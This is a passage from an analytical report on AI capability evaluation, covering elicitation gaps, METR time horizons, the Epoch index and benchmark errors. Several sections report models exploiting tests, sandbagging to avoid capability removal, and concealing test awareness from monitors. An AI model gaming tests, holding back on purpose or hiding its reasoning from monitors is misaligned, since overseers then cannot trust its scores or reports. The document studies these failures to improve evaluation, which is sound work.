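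Whichever rule evaluators use, they end up assuming that nobody could easily get much better performance from the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should require developers to state and justify such assumptions, including the assumption of adequate elicitation, and that many of them can't currently be justified well. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. It also suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model and, ideally, having another team try to beat the result. If the second team succeeds, the declaration was wrong. If it fails, that supports the declaration better than the first team's word does, but only to the extent that the second team knew methods the first didn't.

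## What can a score show when a model may exploit the test or hold back?

A model's score can differ from its capability because evaluators used poor prompts or harnesses, but also because of how the model behaved during the test. If a second team fails to beat the first team's score, the first team may already have got the model's best performance, or the model may have held back for both teams.

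Test exploitation, in which a model uses flaws in the test or disallowed methods to raise its score instead of doing the task, can make a score too high. Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, makes a score too low. Test recognition, which most researchers call evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It affects a score only if it changes how the model works, and the score may then go up or down. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) mention in *EvalDetectBench* that a model that recognises a capability test may underperform or use that knowledge to exploit the test.

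### Why these errors can grow with capability

Testing on more tasks reduces the random noise in a score, from a standard deviation of about 5 points on 100 tasks to about half a point on 10,000, but it doesn't remove the errors that arise when a model exploits the test or holds back.

Suppose a model would pass a share p of the tasks if it did them all honestly and as well as it could. It holds back on a share s of those, and it passes a share x of the others by exploiting the test:

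score = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)x

Suppose an older model can do 40% of the tasks on a test and a newer one can do 60%. If neither exploits the test or holds back, they score 40% and 60%. If only the newer model exploits the test, and does so to pass half the tasks it can't do, the scores are 40% and 80%, and its lead looks twice as large as it is. If the newer model holds back on a third of the tasks it can do, both models score 40% and the scores show no improvement.

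We might expect x and s to be larger for stronger models. To exploit a coding test, a model has to understand an unfamiliar system and plan several steps ahead, which are skills the test is also meant to measure. To hold back effectively, it has to work out what the test is for. A weak model can do little of either. A strong model won't necessarily do them, though, and its developer may have trained it not to. The way evaluators word their instructions can matter too, according to METR (2026). So these errors can stay small as models improve, but an evaluator can't assume they are the same size for two models on one scale.

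### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected exploitation, which it calls cheating, at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The result depended on what METR did with those runs:

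| Treatment of runs with exploitation | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

As Transformer points out, 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

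An invented example with two task lengths shows how each rule moves the horizon, the task length at which METR's fitted curve crosses 50%. In 100 attempts at one-hour tasks, a model passes 90 honestly and fails 10. In 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, it passes 30 honestly, exploits the test in 40 and fails 30.

If evaluators count the exploited runs as failures, the success rates are 90% and 30%. The logit of the success rate falls from 2.2 to −0.85 over four doublings of task length, or 0.76 per doubling. It reaches zero, which corresponds to a 50% success rate, after 2.9 doublings, so the horizon is 7.4 hours.

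If evaluators discard the exploited runs, 30 of the remaining 60 long attempts are successes. The success rate at 16 hours is then 50%, so the horizon is 16 hours.

If the exploited runs count as successes, the success rate on the long tasks is 70%. The logit then falls by only 0.34 per doubling and takes 6.5 doublings to reach zero. This puts the horizon at 91 hours, although no task was longer than 16 hours. Because the curve is so flat, five more passes on the long tasks would move the horizon from 91 to 256 hours. Under the first rule, the same five passes would move it only from 7.4 to 8.7 hours.

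The three rules for scoring exploited runs measure different things. Counting these runs as failures measures the length of tasks the model usually completes legitimately, given its actual habits. This is a cautious estimate of what it can do, because it might have succeeded honestly in some of those runs. Counting them as successes measures the length of tasks it can pass by any means, which is a reasonable measure of the test's security but a poor measure of software engineering ability.

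Discarding the exploited runs measures how well the model does when it doesn't exploit the test. That matches its honest ability only if it exploits tasks it could have done as often as tasks it couldn't. If it mostly exploits tasks it can't do, discarding those runs removes would-be failures and makes the estimated horizon too long. In the invented example, the model's honest success rate on long tasks could be anything from 30% to 70%, depending on how many of the 40 exploited tasks it could have done. The same records therefore fit any horizon between 7.4 and 91 hours.

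METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. Discarding runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The standard rule avoids both problems, but it counts every exploit that METR failed to detect as a success, and the upper end of its interval is still eight times the lower end.

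Exploitation had mattered much less in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier. METR found it in 14 of 385 runs, and counting those as failures lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Counting them as successes and also excluding the seven flawed tasks gave 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing, so its conclusion was the same under every treatment. For Sol, the interval extends past 20 hours even under the strictest rule.

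METR therefore relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It inferred from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

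When evaluators can find and remove the flaw, a fourth option is to run the task again. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, after flagging 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. With the leaks removed, the model still got 8 of them right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still got 5 of its 11 flagged problems right, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Marking all the flagged answers wrong would have made both models' scores too low, while leaving them in would have made the scores too high. The numbers are small, but they show that a model may exploit a test even on tasks it can do legitimately. Rerunning the task works only if the model doesn't find another flaw the second time.

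### How often do models recognise a test?

Li and colleagues assembled 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each record, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure the model. They used AUC to measure how well the answers distinguished test records from ordinary ones, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-model families. Scores in Anthropic's family rose from 0.76 to 0.89.

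Tests of whether a model can recognize an evaluation may also underestimate that ability if they use the wrong questions. Questions that detected it in one model could do little better than chance with another, and Li and colleagues found that using the same set for every model lowered some AUC values by up to 0.08. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested seems to depend less on its size than on its training. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models and found that a tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07 to AUC, while instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Some of the models' success came only from recognizing how tests usually look. On prompts where a benchmark-like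 format no longer indicated a test, the best AUC fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well fell to about chance. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, so the newest closed models may depend less on format.

All these figures come from asking models directly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, instead looked at what a model wrote in its reasoning without being asked. They followed a capabilities-focused part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, the share of responses in which the model mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this part of training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

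That zero is only partly reassuring. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found that a broader habit, which they call metagaming, increased on both kinds of test. Metagaming is reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or monitored. A model that works out how a grader operates is closer to being able to exploit it, though successful exploitation stayed very rare in the training environments over the same period.

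To find out how recognising a test affects results, researchers have to compare a model's behaviour with and without that recognition. Most of these comparisons concern safety. Nayan and colleagues sent harmful requests to 35 models, which complied 18.0% of the time on average. When the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, compliance fell to 13.2%. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt described the situation as real, so the models may have been reacting to any hint that their answer mattered. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), suppressed test awareness inside several models. Some became safer, while others, notably Qwen3, carried out harmful tasks twice as often in scenarios framed as real.

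These experiments don't show how much recognizing a test changes a model's capability score. In the closest experiment, Nayan and colleagues told 35 models that they were being tested, then had them sort test prompts from ordinary ones. With this cue, 21 models did worse than without it and 14 did better. The task isn't a capability benchmark, but the result suggests that no single correction would suit every model.

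### From a low score to low capability

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually hope for a low score, and from it they want to conclude that the model's capability is low. The argument needs several premises:

1. The model passed few of the tasks, and the tasks represent the capability.
2. The prompts, tools and computing budget allowed the model to perform at its best.
3. The model tried to do the tasks as well as it could.
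4. The evaluators marked as failures only tasks that the model couldn't have done by legitimate means.

Poor elicitation makes the second premise false, and deliberate underperformance makes the third false. Exploiting the test usually undermines the opposite argument, from a high score to high capability. But if evaluators mark exploited runs as failures, exploitation can make the fourth premise false here, as it would have for the eight BrowseComp problems that Opus 4.6 could solve without it. Recognizing the test doesn't make any premise false by itself, but it casts doubt on the third if the model then holds back, and on the fourth if it looks for flaws.

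Even a modest chance that a model would hold back makes a failed test much weaker evidence that it lacks a capability. In the earlier calculation, a failed test under good elicitation (e = 0.9) lowered the probability that a model has the capability from 50% to about 9%. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that a model with the capability would hold back. Then e falls to 0.63, and the failed test lowers the probability only to about 27%.

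Evaluators have observed models deliberately underperforming in tests where a high score had unwelcome consequences for the model. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid having capabilities removed. This shows that deliberate underperformance is possible under contrived conditions, but not how common it is in ordinary capability tests, where a low score may not benefit the model. Models that try to game a test can also misjudge what it measures. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about this in about 70% of the samples where it tried to game one of Apollo's tests.

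### What the usual checks leave open

METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily tell that METR's tasks were tests and acknowledged that it had no great way to rule out deliberate underperformance. METR relied on three kinds of indirect evidence.

METR first compared its result with other benchmarks and with its own impressions of the model, which all pointed to a mild improvement over GPT-5. One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks METR expected to be similar to those the model had trained on. Agreement among these results makes a fault specific to one test unlikely, but it can't exclude a fault that all the tests share, such as a model holding back whenever it recognises a test of software skills. For Sol, METR also cited the long-term trend, which is reasonable evidence about a typical new model but would miss a model that departs from the trend.

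METR relied on further assurances from OpenAI, again without verifying them. OpenAI said it hadn't artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. These assurances cover causes that an outside evaluator could hardly discover alone, but they can't cover anything OpenAI didn't know. OpenAI also reviewed METR's posts on both models before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat these evaluations as formal oversight.

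The third check was to read the model's transcripts. METR ran a monitor based on GPT-5 over the 385 Codex-Max runs to find exploitation. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and people confirmed exploitation in 14 of them. It had caught 95% of known cases from other models, so it probably missed few here, provided Codex-Max's exploits resembled those cases. The monitor could miss a new kind of exploit, and people would then miss it too because they reviewed only the flagged runs.

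METR searched much less thoroughly for deliberate underperformance. It examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, 50 from special misbehaviour scenarios and only 31 from its AI research tasks. The monitor flagged seven, all false alarms. In an earlier trial, it had caught 79% of artificial examples. Even with perfect detection and a random sample, finding no cases in 81 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%.

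A transcript can reveal that a model is holding back only if the model writes about it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that all six open models they examined distinguished tests from ordinary conversations in their internal activity (AUC above 0.7 at the best layer). Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of this awareness. The internal signal may partly reflect format, since they compared benchmark questions with ordinary chats. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* provides more direct evidence. When researchers strengthened a specially trained model's internal signal of being in a test, its test-specific behaviour increased more than its mentions of tests did.

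A drop in how often a model mentions being tested is hard to interpret. Sol mentioned that it was in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did, and according to Transformer, OpenAI cautions in its system card that this could mean either less awareness or better concealment. When further training cut metagaming in one o3 test from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or had stopped writing it down. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6, but it adds that sufficiently subtle cases could easily have escaped its checks, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

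METR also argued that Codex-Max was too unreliable on long tasks to mislead evaluators in a sophisticated way. It based this on projections from earlier models, so the argument didn't depend on the scores in question, but it becomes weaker as models become more capable. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported it, and says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour.

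Evaluators with access to a model's internal activity could try to directly suppress its recognition that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write Python code with type hints (labels for the kind of data a function expects) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then altered its internal activity during a test, and it behaved as it did in ordinary use. They knew which behaviour to look for, but evaluators checking for deliberate underperformance usually won't. Heidari and colleagues also found that strong versions of this alteration degraded their models' output. A rise in a model's score when evaluators suppress recognition is good evidence that it had been holding back. If the score stays the same or falls, the model may already have been doing its best, or the alteration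 may have failed or harmed its performance.

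## How far can results be extrapolated beyond a benchmark's range?

Even if evaluators elicit a model's capabilities well, and the model performs as well as it can without exploiting loopholes, its score describes only the tasks in the test. People often want to know about things outside the test, such as how strong a model is when it passes nearly every task, whether a model that can do a day's work could also do a month's, or what models will be able to do in 2028.

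Each kind of extrapolation depends on a different assumption. To estimate the ability of a model that passes nearly every task, evaluators have to trust the link function where it is almost flat. To extrapolate from day-long tasks to month-long ones, they have to assume that the tasks differ only in length. To forecast capabilities in 2028, they have to assume they know how the pace of progress will change. Poor elicitation can make any of these extrapolations wrong, and in a trend over time it can look exactly like a change in the pace of progress.

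### Near the ceiling

Test B, from the earlier example with two tests, has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1.5. A score on it implies this capability:

C = 2 + ln(score / (1 − score)) / 1.5

If the test consists of 100 equally hard tasks, luck gives each estimate a standard error, which is roughly how much it would vary if evaluators repeated the test with new tasks of the same kind:

standard error = 1 / (1.5 × √(100 × score × (1 − score)))

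| Score on test B | Implied capability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| 82% | 3.0 | 0.17 |
| 95% | 4.0 | 0.31 |
| 98% | 4.6 | 0.48 |
| 99% | 5.1 | 0.67 |
| 100% | no upper limit | none |

One more percentage point on the test raises a model's estimated capability by about 0.03 when its score is near 50%, but by almost 0.5 between 98% and 99%. On a 100-task test, the score varies less by chance near the top (by 1.4 points at 98%, compared with 5 points at 50%), but the capability estimate is over three times as uncertain because each point corresponds to a much larger difference in capability. Evaluators would need about 1,280 tasks instead of 100 to measure a model at 98% as precisely as one at 50%.

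A perfect score gives only a lower limit on capability. A model with a true success rate of 97% would pass all 100 tasks about 5% of the time, so a perfect score suggests that capability is probably above 4.3, but it could be 5 or 50.

The choice of link function also matters much more near the top of a benchmark's range. A score of 60% implies a capability of 2.27 under both an S-curve and a straight line that matches the S-curve's slope at its midpoint. But a score of 98% implies 3.3 under the line and 4.6 under the S-curve. Both shapes fit Epoch's data about equally well, so we can't tell from the data which estimate to believe.

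Epoch's index limits this problem by requiring each model to have several scores well away from the floor and ceiling, but its estimates for recent models are still less certain. In data from Epoch AI, the 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 is 3.2 points wide, while the interval for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which is 15 points higher on the index, is 6.4 points wide. The intervals differ partly because Epoch fixes GPT-5 at exactly 150, and o3 is much closer to that score than Fable 5 is. But strong models also have fewer tests hard enough for them. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's version of the index, most of the benchmarks Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview were below the model's level, which widened the uncertainty in its score.

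### Mistakes in the test

Suppose one of test B's 100 tasks has the wrong answer in its key. A model that would otherwise pass half the tasks loses half a percentage point on average, which lowers its estimated capability by about 0.01, while a model that would otherwise pass 99% loses a full point, which lowers its estimate by almost 0.5. No model can score above 99% by answering correctly, so its estimated capability can't exceed 5.1, however capable it is.

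Evaluators can correct for this if they know how many tasks are faulty. If they don't, a high score is hard to interpret. A score of 98% implies a capability of 4.6 if the answer key has no mistakes and 5.1 if it has one. If it has two, 98% is a perfect score on the remaining tasks, and the score again sets no upper limit on the capability estimate.

Real benchmarks can have far more mistakes than this. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones in the hardest tier, out of an original 50. If all 19 had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the old version of that tier. Backlist's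 *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* repeats Epoch's finding that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same. The old scores were therefore still useful for ranking models, but less reliable for extrapolation.

It is easier to estimate a ceiling on scores from the errors in SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82. In one case, the tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair would fail unless the model happened to choose that name.

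Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI considers them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person, which puts the practical ceiling at around 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the preceding six months. Models were running out of problems they could fairly solve, which someone who assumed a ceiling of 100% could easily have mistaken for a slowdown in software engineering progress.

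A model can still exceed such a ceiling if it has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that wasn't in the task description, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had introduced that setting. So a score above 84% might reflect the training data more than skill in repairing software.

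Mistakes in tests also limit how reliable evaluators can show a model to be. In a post published by METR (2026), a main author on the time-horizon work explains why METR can't estimate 99% time horizons. If 2% of the tasks at every length are broken, no model can score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero. Even without broken tasks, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, but its whole suite has about 230.

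### Claude Opus 4.6 and the edge of METR's tasks

In METR's formula, a task's difficulty depends only on how long it takes people, so the formula can produce a horizon longer than any task in the suite. None of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours. In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how much its estimates depended on choices it could reasonably have made differently, focusing on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model at the time.

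| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as passed | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only the private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use only the private tasks and adjust for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

As Lewis's example showed, passing more short tasks shortens the 50% horizon because it makes the fitted curve steeper. Under METR's S-curve, a model like Opus 4.6 should almost never fail short tasks, so even a few failures flatten the curve substantially. There are no tasks beyond 30 hours to pull the flatter curve down. Removing the short failures also almost doubles the 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours.

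METR also tried about ten other ways to fit the success rates, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume almost nothing about the curve's shape. Across these fits, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. One alternative, which gave every model the same slope, best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Estimating a separate slope for each model, as METR usually does, apparently adds more noise than information.

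About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out usually changes a model's 50% horizon by only 5–10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop comes from a handful of AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5's success rates were between 0% and 50%, while Opus 4.6's were between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks. They involve optimising something, which Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at. METR suspects that the large drop just reflects how much a few tasks can matter at the upper end of the suite.

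The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4. The lengths of the longest tasks are mostly guesses. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The tasks listed as longest are likely to include many whose lengths were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

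METR estimated how much errors in the task lengths affect the horizon by adding further random errors, observing how the horizon changed, and projecting that relationship back to zero error. This is itself an extrapolation, and METR warns against relying on the exact results. Adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

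METR notes that most of these alternatives stay within the wide interval it already reports, and it considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. But nearly all the alternatives give Opus 4.6 a shorter horizon, so METR's 12-hour estimate is probably too high. Estimates for earlier models were much less sensitive because the suite had plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than their horizons.

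Two months later, an even stronger model reached the edge of the suite. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. The lower end of the interval is below METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview may well be the weaker model, since errors in the tasks tend to affect both models in the same direction, but it does mean that METR can't tell how large the improvement was. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. (For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to score exploited runs mattered even more.)

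Before METR published its estimate, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had started from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and estimated Mythos Preview's at 87 hours. That is well above METR's interval, though METR's suite couldn't reliably measure a horizon that long. The article's other evidence was that Mythos Preview had completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. Those tasks were of the relevant length, but there were only three of them.

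Adding long tasks to a benchmark helps more than fitting better curves. METR's January update increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. After the update, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

### Long tasks differ in more than length

Even a perfect curve would describe success only on tasks like the ones in the suite, and length is only a rough guide to difficulty even for those tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Features other than length therefore decide most of the outcomes, so new tasks of the same length but with a different mix of those features could give a different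 success rate.

The differences between subjects are much greater. METR's January post reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceive images poorly. It also mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between price and model success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs. If price reflects hours of work, the time-horizon formula doesn't hold for these software tasks, and the post says the reason is still unclear.

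Tasks that take months usually involve other people, but every task in METR's suite is self-contained. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI system can complete a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager or with none. As the post points out, results from the suite can't show which, because no task involves interacting with a person.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than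 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that extrapolations from METR's chart and Epoch's index greatly overestimate the length of research tasks that AI can complete in practice. It cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, and finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations implied.

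These are good reasons not to read a month-long horizon as the ability to do a month of somebody's job, but they are weaker evidence about what the models could do at their best. Employees choose which tasks to hand over and how much effort to put into prompts and tools, so a low success rate at work may come from poor elicitation as well as a lack of capability.

### How a growing gap bends a trend

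The size of the elicitation gap may also change over time. Suppose the true capability of the best models, C, rises by 15 points a year on Epoch's index, which is about the rate that Epoch AI found after the speed-up of April 2024. Up to 160 points, evaluators get the best out of every model. Above 160, the gap grows by 0.4 points for each additional point of capability:

gap = 0.4 × (C − 160)

measured capability = C − gap = 0.6 × C + 64

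The measured value therefore rises by only 0.6 × 15 = 9 points a year.

| Year | True capability | Elicitation gap | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| 1 | 175 | 6 | 169 |
| 2 | 190 | 12 | 178 |
| 3 | 205 | 18 | 187 |

Now suppose that elicitation keeps working perfectly and true progress slows to 9 points a year. The measured values are again 160, 169, 178 and 187. Evaluators could add more models and more benchmarks of the same kind without learning whether progress had slowed or elicitation had failed. By year 3, true capability differs by 18 points between the two cases. At Epoch's estimate of about five points per doubling of the time horizon, the true horizon would be about 12 times as long as the measured one if elicitation had failed.

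Nine points a year is also close to the rate of about eight that Epoch found for the years before April 2024, so a growing gap could make it look as if the faster progress since then had ended.

If the gap between true and measured capability grows by k points for each point of true capability, the measured rate is (1 − k) times the true rate. A measured rise of 9 points a year is compatible with a true rise of 9 (if k is 0), 15 (if k is 0.4) or 45 (if k is 0.8). A constant gap of any size makes every model look weaker but doesn't change the slope. Trend estimates therefore depend less on how good elicitation is than on whether it is getting better or worse relative to the models.

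Improving elicitation can make measured capability rise faster than true capability. Suppose true capability rises by 9 points a year, from 160 to 178 over two years. Measured capability starts 12 points too low because the harnesses are poor, but evaluators improve them and close the gap by 6 points a year. Measured capability then rises from 148 to 178, or 15 points a year. In the third year, the gap is closed and measured progress slows to 9 points a year, although true capability is still rising at the same rate.

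A closing elicitation gap can add no more to measured progress than its original size, here 12 points, but a growing gap can go on hiding progress for as long as capability keeps rising. It is therefore harder to attribute a long period of fast measured progress to better elicitation than to attribute a long slowdown to worse elicitation.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports a significant upgrade to the benchmark's harness in February 2026. If a chart compares models tested before that month with models tested after it, some of the apparent progress may come from the new harness. METR tries several harnesses on practice tasks and picks a suitable one for each new model. This is sensible for finding out what people could do with the best setup available at the time. But the resulting trend combines improvements in the models with improvements in the harnesses, so it can't show how much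 the models alone have improved.

### Retesting old models

The most direct way to tell these explanations apart is to run old and new models with both the old and the new elicitation methods. In the growing-gap example, a method that works would raise the year 3 model from 187 to 205 and leave the year 0 model at 160. If progress had really slowed, neither score would rise. In the closing-gap example, the later harness would raise the year 0 model from 148 to 160, and the apparent speed-up would disappear.

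The test is better at finding a gap than at ruling one out. If neither model improves, progress may have slowed, or the new method may also fail on the strongest model. Evaluators can make the second explanation less likely by trying several methods that fail for different reasons, such as a new harness and fine-tuning.

In January 2026, METR retested existing models with a larger set of tasks and new testing software. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Because estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models had not changed.

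To find out whether the new software was responsible, METR ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and the new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, with horizons of about 9 and 94 minutes, compared with 6 and 78 minutes with the new software. But METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the change, and that most of it came from the new tasks and from chance. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

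The comparison is limited by the fact that METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others and partly because the earliest ones would have needed a very different harness. The longer evaluators wait to retest a model, the greater the risk that they will be unable to. It would help if developers kept old models available to evaluators, or if evaluators ran every model with more methods than they needed at the time.

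Comparing different kinds of task doesn't reliably separate the explanations either. Elicitation should fail first where nobody can demonstrate the task or check the answers, so a growing elicitation gap should slow measured progress on those tasks but not on programming and mathematics. METR's November results look roughly like this. But developers also need checkable answers to train models by reinforcement learning, so a model may score poorly at judging philosophical arguments because evaluators can't bring out its ability or because its developer never managed to train that ability.

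### Epoch's forecast for October 2028

Ho and colleagues' forecast depends on all of these extrapolations. They found that the best models had gained 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They extended that trend by three years and forecast a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. That gain is larger than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. They then used their formula to convert this capability to a METR time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

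Those weeks seem to be 168 hours long, because with weeks of that length the formula gives the ends of the interval for growth of 0.45 and 0.67 units a year. A time horizon counts hours of skilled work, so 17 of these weeks would be almost 2,900 hours, or about 71 working weeks of 40 hours. The central estimate is harder to reproduce. A capability of 4.4 gives about 11 weeks, and growth of exactly 0.55 units a year from GPT-5's level gives about 8. These capabilities differ by only 0.1 or 0.2 units, but the horizon doubles every 0.19 units, so even small differences in capability change it a lot.

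METR originally extrapolated far more cautiously. It used the longer trend, in which the horizon doubles every six to seven months, and projected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. Even the low end of Ho and colleagues' interval, about 440 hours, is more than twice as long and is forecast for a date over a year earlier.

Their interval also appears to cover only uncertainty about the growth rate, since the two ends of the growth estimate are enough to reproduce it. It leaves out any error in the line used to convert capability to time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted that line to models with horizons of a few hours at most, and METR's longest task was about 30 hours, so the data don't show that the relationship stays linear for tasks that take a year.

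Ho and colleagues tested their method by checking what it would have predicted in September 2024, a date they chose because it was close to the worst case for the method. The extrapolation would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because developers then began to release reasoning models. This small error is encouraging, but a one-year test is limited evidence for a three-year forecast.

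A small error in estimated capability can also cause a large error in the predicted time horizon. A forecaster who missed a speed-up like the one in April 2024 for a whole year would estimate capability 0.34 units too low and predict a horizon about 3.5 times too short. A strict backtest would also have to build the scale only from scores that existed in September 2024, because later benchmarks can change the estimates for earlier models.

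The capability forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Growth of 0.55 units a year corresponds to about 13 points a year on Epoch's public index. At that rate, starting from GPT-5's score of 150, the best model would score 159–161 in June 2026, depending on whether we count from GPT-5's release or from the date of Ho and colleagues' forecast. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5 (interval 159.3–165.8). Epoch now estimates a steady trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. These results support the assumed pace of growth, but only as measured by the index. If the elicitation gap had been growing, neither the forecast nor this comparison would have shown it.

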